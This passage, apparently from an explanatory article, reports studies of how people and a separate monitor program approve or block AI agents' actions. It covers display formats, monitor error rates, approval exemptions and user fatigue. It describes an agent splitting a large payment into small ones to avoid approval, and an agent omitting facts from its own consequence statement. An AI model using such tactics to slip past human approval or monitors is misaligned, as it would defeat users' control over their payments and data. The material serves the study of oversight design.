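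| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

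The last display quoted the user's original restriction and highlighted the earlier steps that mattered. It then showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so participants still had to compare the agent's actions with the restriction.

About three quarters of the total fall in unsafe approvals came before the last display, as participants got more facts. Organizing those facts may have helped further. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last display lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so they can't rule out that the two displays work equally well.

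Even with the last display, participants approved 7 of the 40 visibly unsafe requests, such as a transfer to a recipient the user had prohibited. Given a trusted card, the AI models in Kodathala and colleagues' study missed far fewer bad requests, but the two studies used different requests, and neither compared people with models on the same task.

Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in practice. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people made the same decisions as in the experiment, those shown a short description would approve between five and six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 harmless ones. Those shown the last display would approve between two and three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones. The last display would stop three more unsafe actions, but it would add 58 mistaken refusals and, at the median times, nearly five hours of reading. This could be worthwhile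 for bank transfers but not for file searches. People who rarely see an unsafe request may also read less carefully than the participants, which would make the display less useful.

### Who writes the statement of consequences

If the agent wrote the statement of consequences, it could leave out whatever might lead to a refusal. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program called a *monitor* writes the statement from a record of the agent's actions. When the agent creates a file, the monitor notes which data went into it, and the new file inherits the history of those data. The monitor then compares the effect of a pending action with the user's restrictions. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports the result as unknown.

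The researchers tested the monitor on 120 prohibited actions and 120 permitted ones:

| | Prohibited actions | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a violation | 107 | 5 |
| Reported as unknown | 6 | 2 |
| Passed as allowed | 7 | 113 |

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In a test with a small language model as the agent, blocking every flagged or unknown action cut the runs with a prohibited action from 52 of 120 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 without the monitor. When part of the record was missing, it completed only 76.7 percent of them. Software may therefore be the better safeguard when the user's rule is clear and the record is complete, leaving people to judge the unknown cases.

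A wrong statement could do more harm than no statement. Hossain and colleagues call it "a new point of trust", because a user who relies on it may stop checking the log. Everyone in their experiment saw only correct statements, so the results don't show whether people would notice a wrong one. In its own test, the monitor classified 7 of the 120 prohibited actions as allowed, and in such a case the display might reassure a user.

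A correct statement can still leave out the most important fact. The statement about the invoice data might be true and complete as far as the auditor is concerned, but not mention that the file also contains employees' bank details. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the statement and the same number with the plain log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence was too short to explain the chain.

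Whoever writes the statement has some of the power of an official who writes a ballot summary. A fixed program is predictable but can't cover every fact that a user might care about. An AI model could select facts more flexibly but might still miss an important one, as the detectors that check agents' reports can. The display in the experiment limits this power by quoting the user's restriction and linking the statement to the underlying records, so she can check the statement if she takes the time.

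### Actions that need no approval

A display cannot help when the agent may act without asking. European payment rules let banks skip the usual approval for several kinds of payment, including repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, payments to anyone on a list the payer has approved, and online payments of up to €30. The €30 exception ends once earlier payments of this kind total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which limit the bank applies.

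Without a cumulative limit, someone could split a large payment into small ones that need no approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, this worked every time without such a limit and never with one. By default, ASU requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, not counting read-only actions.

ASU also lets a user allow similar actions in advance. The recipients and accounts stay fixed, while the amount can vary up to a limit. In the simulations, this option helped an approver who read most of the card, because an action with a new recipient no longer looked like another routine request. But with a careless approver, the success rate of one kind of harmful action rose from 30 to 70 percent, because a single approval also covered later actions.

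Asking for approval of every action doesn't solve the problem if people tire of reading requests. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this fatigue by assuming that each request makes the user more likely to approve the next. Harmful actions succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62 percent when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, they succeeded in 31 percent, mostly through actions that this policy let through without approval. The best policy depends on how quickly people tire, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.
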